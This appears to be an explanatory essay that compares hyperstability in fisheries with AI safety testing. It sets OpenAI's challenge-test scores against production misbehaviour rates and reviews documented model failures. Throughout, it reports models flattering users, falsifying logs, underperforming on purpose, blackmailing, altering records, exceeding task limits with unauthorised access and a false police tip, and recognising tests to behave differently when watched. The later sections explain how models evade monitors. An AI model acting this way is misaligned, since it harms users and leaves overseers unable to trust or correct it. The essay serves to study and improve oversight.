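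Models can react to being tested, for example by recognising an exam-style question and behaving better than they would in ordinary use. Fish can also react to being fished. *Empirical Evidence for Species-Specific Export of Fish Naïveté* suggests that wariness of hooks may make catch rates fall faster than abundance more often than scientists had believed, especially in species that are easy to catch. Wary fish make a stock look smaller than it is, which mainly means that the fishery catches less than it could. A model that behaves well only during tests creates the opposite error, because it makes its failures look rarer than they are.

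Developers have a large advantage over fisheries scientists because they can copy what they study. Finding a failure also leaves the model unchanged until someone retrains it, whereas catching a fish usually removes it from the water. To observe one decline in one lake, Dassow and colleagues had to move bass by hand every week. A developer can give the old and new versions of a model identical prompts, as many times as the budget allows. Williams and colleagues do this with real conversations, keeping everything up to a user's message and letting the new model write the next reply. A change in the failure rate between two versions then can't be due to testers having switched to different prompts. But replaying past conversations may miss failures that arise when a new model comes with new tools or attracts new uses.

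## Have safety test scores stayed flat while deployed behaviour got worse?

They have in some categories, at least at OpenAI. Between the releases of GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 in March 2026, the rate of harassing replies in ChatGPT roughly doubled, while the failure rate on OpenAI's harassment test fell slightly. The rate of hateful replies more than tripled, while failures on the hate test halved. In other categories, test results tracked deployed behaviour fairly well, or got worse while deployed behaviour improved.

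These figures come from Williams and colleagues, who studied the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason at length before they answer. To test whether deployment simulation could forecast misbehaviour, they had to compare results on a challenge set with rates measured in production for the same models. Checking for hyperstability requires the same two measurements.

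### How deployment simulation works

The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply, and an automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet. For each known kind, the researchers choose a grader, an AI model with written instructions for spotting that misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast. If it flags 25 hateful replies in 100,000 replayed conversations, the forecast production rate is 25 per 100,000. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

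Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, from two weeks in March 2026, and 200,000 were with each of the earlier models. The sample leaves out Enterprise accounts, temporary chats, work in Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), API traffic and any conversation with an attached file, so the rates may not hold for those uses.

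The graders, all based on GPT-5 Thinking, checked the last reply of each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content such as harassment, and nine concern conduct such as lying about what a tool returned. The production rates count replies that the graders flagged, which were not confirmed as violations. These rates are so low that a grader wrongly flagging one harmless reply in 10,000 would add 10 per 100,000, nearly as much as GPT-5's entire measured rate of hateful replies.

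The test in the comparison is Challenging Prompts, a set OpenAI drew from real conversations. When OpenAI reported results for GPT-5, it said it had deliberately made the set harder than its standard test. The company publishes the scores in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), error rates on the set do not represent average production traffic.

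Challenging Prompts is a stress test, so its scores shouldn't be read as frequencies of bad behaviour in deployment. Their trend still matters because OpenAI uses the scores in launch decisions, according to *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's own summary of the study.

### Test scores against production rates

Nine of the disallowed-content categories have both a challenge score and a production rate. The table compares the first model, GPT-5, with the last, GPT-5.4. The rates and scores are OpenAI's, but the exponents come from putting those figures into the power curve, with the production rate as the true quantity and the failure rate on the challenge set as the index.

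| Category | Production rate per 100,000 turns | Failures on challenge set | Calculated b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.1 → 4.6 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 → 12.3 | 0.9% → 3.4% | 0.8 |
| Hate | 11.4 → 39.0 | 11.7% → 5.7% | −0.6 |
| Harassment | 32.0 → 63.4 | 24.1% → 21.0% | −0.2 |
| Violence (graphic depictions) | 7.7 → 13.7 | 9.1% → 16.9% | 1.1 |
| Other sexual content | 69.4 → 110.2 | 5.4% → 6.7% | 0.5 |
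| Self-harm | 5.6 → 3.7 | 5.1% → 1.3% | 3.3 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 → 15.9 | 1.8% → 2.9% | −0.6 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 → 11.4 | 11.4% → 0.0% | none (score reached zero) |

Production rates rose in six categories. In three of those (extremism, hate and harassment), the challenge score stayed level or improved, so a developer watching only the score would have missed the change. Hate and harassment had exponents below zero, which is worse than hyperstability in the strict sense because the score improved as the production rate rose.

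In the other categories, test scores did not consistently hide deterioration. For graphic violence, the test failure rate rose almost exactly in proportion to the production rate. Help with violent wrongdoing became less than half as common in production, but the test failure rate rose, which was a false alarm. For non-violent wrongdoing, both measures improved, but test failures fell to zero while about a third of production failures remained. The exponent for self-harm is weak evidence because the production figures amount to only about 11 flagged replies for GPT-5 and 26 for GPT-5.4.

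The nine production rates add up to 195 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5 and 274 for GPT-5.4, an increase of 41%. Over the same period, the average failure rate on the nine challenge tests fell from 7.7% to 6.4%. The production total is a rough measure, because about half of the increase is sexual content and one reply can count in two categories. The production rates are also low, adding up to less than 0.3% of replies even for GPT-5.4.

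Extremism best fits the pattern in the title question, but it has the weakest evidence. With 200,000 conversations each, GPT-5.1's rate of 2.0 would be four flagged replies and GPT-5.2's rate of 0.8 about two. GPT-5's rate of 0.1 would be a fifth of one reply, so it must come from a larger sample than the paper lists. GPT-5.4's rate is more reliable because it reflects about 30 replies. Behaviour in production has probably worsened since GPT-5, though it is unclear by how much, and the test score could not have gone any lower.

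The increases for hate and harassment are too large to be sampling error. If each conversation counts once, hateful replies rose from about 23 in 200,000 conversations to about 270 in 700,000, an increase of roughly 2.2- to 5.2-fold (95% range). For harassment, the range is about 1.5- to 2.6-fold.

Scores on a different kind of test improved while deployed behaviour got worse. OpenAI also has AI models play difficult users in long conversations, and counts the unsafe replies. One of these tests covers emotional reliance, in which a chatbot encourages someone to depend on it in a harmful way. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, unsafe replies on this test fell from 4.7% to 1.5%, and OpenAI concluded that the new model outperformed its predecessors. In production, the rate of such replies rose about two and a half times, from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000. The two graders may not apply the same standard, and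 hostile role-play differs a good deal from ordinary use, but the test result did not predict the increase in production.

### Hate, one release at a time

Comparing only the first and last models hides what happened in between. For hate, the challenge score moved in the same direction as deployed behaviour at every release, but its overall change from the first model to the last was in the opposite direction.

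| Release | Production rate | Challenge failures | Calculated b | b with revised scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 11.4 → 38.0 | 11.7% → 15.9% | 0.25 | not available |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 38.0 → 17.8 | 15.9% → 2.1% | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 17.8 → 39.0 | 2.1% → 5.7% | 1.3 | −0.3 |

With GPT-5.1, failures in production more than tripled while test failures rose by about a third, which is strong hyperstability. With GPT-5.2, production failures fell by half but test failures fell by 87%. Both rose again with GPT-5.4, which brought production failures back to their earlier peak but test failures to only about a third of their earlier peak.

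The middle step resembles the case in which developers fix only what testers find. If OpenAI had trained GPT-5.2 on prompts like those in the challenge set, failures on the set would have fallen further than failures elsewhere, and the test results would have kept looking good. This explanation is plausible, but Williams and colleagues do not test it. OpenAI discloses that two of its tests of prompt injection (hidden instructions that try to hijack a model) came from the same data as its training, but that disclosure does not concern the hate test.

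A change in the measurement could produce the same pattern. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives new scores for the older models on a test with the same name, and GPT-5.2's failure rate for hate rises from 2.1% to 7.3%. With the revised scores, test results improve between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 while production behaviour gets worse, and the last exponent changes from 1.3 to −0.3. OpenAI attributes such differences to normal variation in its tests and to later versions of the models. The production rates date from the original launches, so the revised scores may be for slightly different versions of the models.

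GPT-5.5's score is even less stable. Its failure rate for hate was 13.2% at first, but OpenAI traced this to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported a failure rate of 0% for the same model, after the company had merged its hate and harassment tests. Changes to the test therefore moved the score by 13 percentage points, about as much as the biggest change in the table.

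Williams and colleagues also fitted a line to scores and production rates, but with the two the other way round, because they wanted to predict production from the score:

log(production rate) = α × log(score) + β

If the relationship were exact, α would be 1/b. With noisy data, α can be far from 1/b, for the same reason that a noisy survey makes catch rates look hyperstable. Each category had three earlier models to fit. For hate, those three points give an α of about 0.16, which would imply a b of about 6, but fitting them in the other direction gives a b of about 0.5. Neither slope is reliable, because the score accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the production rate.

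The forecasts from these lines were poor as a result. The line for hate predicted a rate of 18.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, less than half the actual 39.0. The line for sexual content sloped downwards because the production rate had moved in the opposite direction to the test score. When GPT-5.4 did worse on the test, the line therefore predicted that the production rate would improve to 53.9, but the actual rate was 110.2.

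### Did the models change, or the conversations?

A production rate depends on what people ask for as well as on how the model responds. If more users asked for hateful material in the spring of 2026 than in the previous summer, the rate would rise even if the model hadn't changed. The score on a fixed set of prompts should stay flat in that case, and it would not be hyperstable in the sense of failing to register a decline in the model.

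The simulation can roughly separate the two effects because it runs the old and new models on the same conversations. For hate, the simulated rate changed by a factor of about 1.7 with GPT-5.1, 0.7 with GPT-5.2 and 1.8 with GPT-5.4, which multiply to 2.1 over the three releases, compared with 3.4 in production. If the simulation is roughly right, the models became about twice as likely to write something hateful in a given conversation, and a change in the conversations accounts for the rest of the increase.

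That second effect can be large. GPT-5.1 wrote 20.2 hateful replies per 100,000 when it replayed conversations from the time of GPT-5, and 37.9 when it replayed its own. The model's earlier replies in a conversation may also have led it in a worse direction, so users may not be responsible for the whole difference.

The simulation can't show where the increase in harassment came from, because it misses about half of the behaviour. When GPT-5.1 replayed its own conversations, the simulation found 34.2 harassing replies per 100,000, while the real rate was 70.4. Over the three releases, the simulated rate rose by only about 16% while the production rate doubled, but this difference is not reliable evidence that most of the change came from users.

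Williams and colleagues also tracked each model's weekly rate of misbehaviour while it was in service. In the median category, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next. Only the largest changes between releases exceeded this ordinary variation. OpenAI also updates the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, so changes in how people use the model don't explain all of the weekly variation either. Small changes in the rate of misbehaviour in production are therefore weak evidence of whether a new model is safer.

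### Which method gets the direction right?

This is why Williams and colleagues focus on changes of at least 1.5 times. Nine categories across three releases give 27 comparisons, and 13 of them showed a change that large. Challenging Prompts got the direction right in 7 of those 13, about as good as a coin toss, while simulation got it right in 12.

Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where the score stayed at zero for every model and so predicted no change. Two were for violent wrongdoing. The last was a rise in sexual content with GPT-5.2, which the simulation also got wrong. Without the ties at zero, Challenging Prompts was right in 7 of 10 comparisons and simulation in 9 of 10, a much smaller gap. In the 14 comparisons with smaller changes, Challenging Prompts was right nine times and simulation eight.

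The 13 comparisons come from only three releases and seven categories, so they are far from independent. With the revised scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the number of successes drops from seven to five, because the GPT-5.4 comparisons for hate and for sexual content involving minors become misses.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeats the comparison of 92% with 54% without mentioning that it rests on 13 cases. It also applies the 92% to all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but across all 20 the simulation was right for 84% of the large changes.

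The simulation's record also looks better now than it did when OpenAI released GPT-5.4. The system card from that time contains an earlier set of simulated forecasts, in which hateful replies fall from about 27 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to about 20 for GPT-5.4. Based on these forecasts, OpenAI thought very significant increases in misbehaviour were unlikely. The actual rate of hateful replies more than doubled. Four of the nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 with this release, and the forecasts in the card had the right direction for only one of them, extremism.

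After the release, the researchers made the simulation more realistic and produced new forecasts, which were right about all four categories. They also compared two simulations so that errors common to both would cancel out. They finalized the new forecasts on 20 April 2026, one day before anyone on the team looked at the production results, so they could not have adjusted the forecasts to fit. But the score of 12 out of 13 comes from this improved version, which they applied to the two earlier releases in retrospect, so OpenAI did not have those forecasts when it decided whether to release each model.

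### Where the simulation failed

Before the release of GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered their hypotheses and the rules for judging them. Two of the hypotheses were that simulation would forecast production rates better than Challenging Prompts would, and better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the number of flagged replies that graders later found.

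| Version of the forecasts | Simulation against Challenging Prompts | Simulation against "no change" |
|---|---|---|
| March, before release | better in 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) | better in 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) |
| April, before seeing results | better in 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) | better in 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) |
| Final, after corrections | better in 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) | better in 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) |

The team added the final row because it found two mistakes after seeing the results. A coding error had made the forecasts from Challenging Prompts worse than they should have been. Someone had also copied one of GPT-5.2's production rates as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the "no change" forecast look worse. Both errors had favoured the simulation. Williams and colleagues report all three versions and warn that the final comparison with Challenging Prompts no longer counts as a confirmed prediction.

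The simulation predicted better overall than assuming no change only in the April version, and by a margin that could easily be chance. In the final version, it did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This pattern is partly inevitable, because assuming no change works well when rates change little. The simulation's advantage in the first group is also of limited use to a developer, who can't know before a release which categories will be in it.

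The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a log scale, across 60 pairs of category and release. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will correlate strongly with the results. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts alone, the correlation works out at about 0.88, and using GPT-5.2's rates unchanged as the forecasts gives about 0.87.

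The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking, the disguised use of the web browser as a calculator. This behaviour began with GPT-5.1, and the audit of simulated replies would have found it before that model's release. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted that the problem would almost disappear when it in fact roughly tripled. A forecast of no change would have been much closer.

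Williams and colleagues looked for the source of such errors by having GPT-5.4 replay its own production conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any remaining gap between simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation or from chance. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the live service, which they have since corrected. Behaviour that involves tools is also harder to reproduce, because a web search may return something different when it is repeated.

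The simulation's forecasts could also be very accurate. GPT-5.2 misreported what its tools had returned in 65 of every 100,000 turns. The simulation predicted a rate of 198 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 207. Challenging Prompts could not have predicted this increase, because it covers only disallowed content.

### Did the models recognise the tests?

A flat score could also come from evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, if newer models recognise tests more often.

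To measure it, Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts from GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or from a test.

| Source of transcripts | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Traditional evaluations | 98.9–100% | 0.8–76% |

The last column shows how often a monitor found GPT-5.2 reasoning about how someone might grade or supervise it. The traditional evaluations include tests for scheming and cheating as well as ordinary maths and coding tests. The copy seems to have recognised them mostly by obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

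This is good evidence that models can tell many traditional tests from real use. It does not explain the results for hate and harassment, because the comparison did not include Challenging Prompts, whose prompts come from real conversations and should be harder for a model to recognise as a test. The comparison also does not show that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had modest effects on its behaviour so far.

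Simulated conversations may also be losing some of their advantage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation that replayed 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. The last figure is not a like-for-like comparison because the original work came from a mixture of models, and results from coding agents may not carry over to chatbots. Astra took about half as many seriously misaligned actions as Sol in the simulation. The reduction was about the same after OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, although a model can detect a test without mentioning it.

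### Later models

The two methods disagree on later models, and the results don't yet show which was right. GPT-5.5 failed 7.5% of the extremism prompts, the first failures in that category since the comparison began, so the earlier models did not get their zero failure rates from prompts that were impossible to fail. OpenAI also published simulated forecasts for GPT-5.5, describing the method as still experimental and sometimes significantly biased. It reported in the GPT-5.6 card that it had since changed the simulation too much to check those forecasts fairly against production.

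For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted about 40% more disallowed sexual content than for GPT-5.5, while failures on the corresponding challenge test went from 5.6% to 5.2%. If production data match the prediction, this will be another case of a test score staying flat while safety declined. For graphic violence, which OpenAI now calls gore, failures on the challenge test rose from 20% to 29%, but the simulation found no statistically significant change.

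The simulation has improved. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own ChatGPT conversations, the simulated rates of disallowed content were typically off by a factor of only 1.2. The simulation also suggested that, in OpenAI's own coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol would more often do things that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's use of the model.

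All the production rates here come from one company, OpenAI, which also built the tests, the graders and the simulation. Outside researchers can't repeat the comparison without OpenAI's conversation logs, although replaying a public collection of older chats gives a rough substitute.

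## Which failures went unseen because checks looked elsewhere?

OpenAI's comparison is unusual because it includes both test scores and production rates. For most other failures that safety checks missed, the evidence is the developer's own account, often without any rates. It is easy to see hyperstability in these accounts with hindsight, because any failure that surprised its developer must have got past some test.

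A case supports the comparison with fisheries only if a metric stayed level or improved, other evidence shows that the behaviour was worse than the metric suggested, and the gap came from where testers looked. The last condition excludes many failures of oversight, such as the northern cod quota for 1989, which was too high mainly because managers set it above what the new assessment supported.

The known cases are also a biased sample, because somebody eventually noticed each of them. They can show how checks miss failures, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

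### The GPT-4o sycophancy release

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

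OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The company tested the model on fixed sets of prompts covering maths, coding, chat and personality. Its safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff tried the model by hand, and a small number of ChatGPT users received it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. Results on the fixed tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the experienced staff thought it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the favourable user data.

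The fixed tests OpenAI used to decide launches missed sycophancy because none of them measured it. OpenAI had researchers working on related behaviour, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

That explanation fits the A/B test less well, because the test covered real users in ordinary conversations, where the problem was. But it recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. People often like being flattered, so a more sycophantic model could score better on these measures. A larger test would have made the result more precise without correcting this bias.

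OpenAI had also started using the thumbs ratings as a reward in training. It initially believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company was training the model on something very close to what it then measured, an example of Goodhart's law. A sycophancy test would have helped with the gap in coverage, but it wouldn't have made user approval a better measure.

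OpenAI published no sycophancy rates from before or after the update, so an exponent cannot be calculated. The evidence that sycophancy got worse is OpenAI's own judgement after two days of use, though it was sure enough to withdraw the update.

The expert testers gave the only warning, and OpenAI has since promised to give such impressions more weight, even when the numbers look good. That seems sensible, since people trying out a model can notice a problem nobody has written a test for. But the account leaves out how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless, so it is hard to know how reliable their warnings are.

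### Short tests and long conversations

ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). Parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a crisis hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it may give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

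In the same statement, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had reduced poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. It did not break this figure down by conversation length, so responses in long conversations could have got worse despite the overall improvement. The following figures are invented.

| Conversations | Failures with the old model | Failures with the new model |
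|---|---|---|
| 900 short | 36 (4%) | 18 (2%) |
| 100 long | 10 (10%) | 15 (15%) |
| All 1,000 | 46 | 33 (down 28%) |

The overall figure is correct, and the new model does fail less often. But people in long conversations are worse off, and they may be the ones who depend on the model most. A developer who tested only the short conversations would report that failures had halved.

Testers probably favour short conversations because long ones take more computing per result. A test with 100 exchanges takes at least as much computing as 100 single-exchange tests, but it produces only one result if graders mark the conversation as a whole. Long conversations also look like a poor use of time to a team that counts how many it tests per day. This resembles the skipper's choice of a nearby ground with reliable catches. OpenAI does not say that computing or time constraints shaped its tests.

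The statement compares short and long conversations at a single point in time, much as the parrotfish study compared reefs, and doesn't show that safeguards got worse between models. It also includes no test score that stayed flat. The case is a good candidate for hyperstability, but the measurements that would confirm it are missing.

OpenAI has since developed evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. In later work on risks that become clear only over time, it reported that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. Gains that large suggest there was a lot of room for improvement, but they don't measure the gap between short and long conversations in 2025.

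### Chat tests and agentic tasks

Many models now work as agents, carrying out tasks in many steps with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Safety training and testing began with chat, and good behaviour in chat may not carry over to agentic tasks.

The clearest example is an Anthropic experiment reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Reward hacking means earning credit for a task by cheating, for example by making a program pass its checks without solving the problem. The researchers taught a model about such tricks, then trained it on real coding tasks where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including attempting sabotage. After ordinary safety training with chat prompts, it behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

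This fits the earlier scenario in which developers fix only what testers find. The chat score improved much more than the model did, as with an exponent above 1. The experiment is stronger evidence than an account of a failed release because the researchers ran both kinds of test on the same model and knew how it had been trained. When they made the safety training more varied, the problem shrank, which supports narrow coverage as the cause.

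But the researchers set out to produce a model that cheats, so the experiment shows that the gap can occur, not that it is common. OpenAI ran some of the study's tests on its o3 model during training and found no misaligned behaviour. That is only weak evidence against the effect, because o3 very rarely cheated successfully in training, and cheating had triggered the problem at Anthropic.

Released models provide a less clear example. Kutasov and colleagues reduced the rate of misconduct in Anthropic's blackmail tests, and Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports the company's claim that newer models no longer show the behaviour at all. Case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog acknowledge the progress on the original tests, but in new scenarios agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached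 a human proxy.

The case studies come from a deliberate search for concrete examples of failure, so they aren't a representative sample. They show that a model can score perfectly on the blackmail tests and still misbehave in other ways. They can't show whether that misconduct has become more or less common, because there is no earlier measurement of it.

### Incidents that nobody had found in the logs

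In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The company found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have got online.

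Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident. The company had many transcripts to search and wanted to disclose quickly, so it used an AI agent to find the relevant ones. The agent missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed this set in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The incident dated from January, so the record had existed for about seven months.

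Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of which had nothing to do with cybersecurity. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

| Search | Transcripts | Incidents found | Incidents per 100 million transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
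| First scan | about 141,000 | 3 | about 2,100 |
| Wide scan | about 481 million | 4 | about 0.8 |

The two rates differ by a factor of about 2,500, although they concern much the same events. Neither is a production rate. The first is high because Anthropic looked where trouble was likely, and the second is low because most of the transcripts gave Claude no opportunity for this kind of incident. The first scan found three of the four incidents in about 0.03% of the material, so it was a very efficient way to find incidents but a poor basis for concluding that there were no more.

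The wide scan is better evidence that the list is complete, but it isn't proof. A search that detects only half of such incidents would find all four known ones about one time in sixteen, and Anthropic knew about these four when it designed the scan.

In October, Anthropic published a second group of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Among other things, Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around restrictions on data access. Anthropic considers these actions significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents and says they had minimal real-world impact.

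In one of these failures, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder on 18 July. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when the company told them in October. They then found it in the website's records, where a filter had marked it as spam.

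The model's task was to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Of these cases, this one is the closest to a random survey, and the selection included a page that a test designer would probably never have picked. But a random sample is useful only if someone examines the results, and nobody noticed this one for ten weeks.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the instructions forbade Claude to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. An automatic check for logins, purchases and personal data could therefore have found nothing wrong. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

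Anthropic missed the fourth cybersecurity incident because of where it searched. The police tip is closer to a case of recorded information that nobody had read. Neither group of incidents involves a safety score that stayed flat.

### Models that recognise a test

A wider or better-aimed search could have found the problem in the cases so far. Such a search may not be enough if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz's November 2026 review quotes the GPT-6.2 Astra system card as reporting more signs of such awareness in that model.

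OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined where models' awareness of being tested comes from. It defines metagaming as reasoning about how someone might grade or supervise the model, when grading and supervision are not part of the scenario given to it. The paper looked at a stage of o3's training that rewarded success on difficult tasks and came before any safety training. Over this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. In tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

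In one test, metagaming became steadily more common while the amount the model wrote stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. The researchers suspect that thinking about the grader helps the model earn rewards, in which case more training of this kind would tend to produce more of it.

However, recognising a test does not always improve the result. The researchers compared o3 at the end of this stage with the version OpenAI released. Their tests included one that gives the model a reason to falsify a log and another that gives it a reason to do badly on purpose, because a high score would prevent its release.

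| Test | Responses with metagaming | Responses with misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately doing badly | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

On the second test, metagaming and misconduct rose together. Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer, because the model may still care about the consequences the scenario describes or misjudge what the testers want.

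The log test is more worrying for anyone who relies on scores, because there are two possible explanations for results that look excellent. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing about the grader while still thinking about it. Both explanations fit the same figures, but they imply very different behaviour when the model believes no one is watching. OpenAI is working on ways to distinguish them.

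Metagaming also occurs in ordinary use. The researchers confirmed it in about 0.03% of assistant turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, which is close to GPT-5's rate of harassing replies. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model knew it was in real use. The rate is far below the 20.6% in alignment tests, but the figures come from different models, and the ChatGPT figure covers a broader kind of reasoning.

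The researchers also describe how repairs could make the problem worse. Developers turn misbehaviour they catch in deployment into new tests, then improve the model until it passes. If a model misbehaves only when it correctly predicts that nobody will notice, developers never catch the misbehaviour, so it survives every round of repairs. The researchers raise this as a possibility and did not observe it.

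*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body. The experts disagreed about whether evidence from honeypots, scenarios built to tempt a model into misconduct, is meaningful. The institute concluded in May 2026 that existing oversight methods largely work well for current systems, but that models were increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour.

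The closest parallel in fisheries is a fish that has learned to avoid hooks. Its wariness lowers catchability, which can be written into the simple equation for a catch rate:

index = q × (1 − r) × N

Here N is the production failure rate, q is the constant ratio between test failures and production failures, and r is the share of failures that disappear from the test because the model recognises it and behaves well. Suppose r rises from 0 to 60% between two models, and the test and production failure rates both start at 100.

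| Production failures | Failures on the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 → 50 | 100 → 20 | improvement exaggerated |
| 100 → 100 | 100 → 40 | improvement that did not happen |
| 100 → 250 | 100 → 100 | deterioration hidden |

In the first row, failures and their visibility fall together, with an exponent of about 2.3. This is hyperdepletion, as on a busy lake. The score stays flat only if failures rise just enough to cancel the effect of recognition, as in the last row. The exponent between those two models would be 0, so the score would be hyperstable by definition, although the mechanism is the same one that makes wary fish look scarce.

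A falling failure rate may deserve as much suspicion as a flat one when models are getting better at recognising tests. Replaying real conversations makes tests harder to recognise but not impossible, as the results for GPT-6 Astra showed.

Every copy of a new model can recognise tests from the first day, whereas fish become wary one at a time. Catchability can therefore change abruptly at a release, with no gradual trend to alert anyone.

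### Reasoning that no longer appears in writing

Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only while the important reasoning appears in the text. If a model can do more of that reasoning without writing it down, a monitor will find fewer problems even when the model isn't trying to hide them. Assessors of the northern cod blamed cold water for a similar gap in their surveys.

Suppose a model misbehaves ten times a week and a monitor catches eight of those cases by reading the model's written reasoning. A later model misbehaves twenty times a week, but its reasoning reveals only eight cases. The number of detections stays flat because the reasoning has become less informative, and assigning more staff to read the flagged cases would not uncover the other twelve.

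There is now good evidence that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AI Security Institute's findings. The previous best among models the institute had tested was about six minutes. Both times are estimates of how hard the problems are, and maths problems may not be typical of the reasoning behind misconduct.

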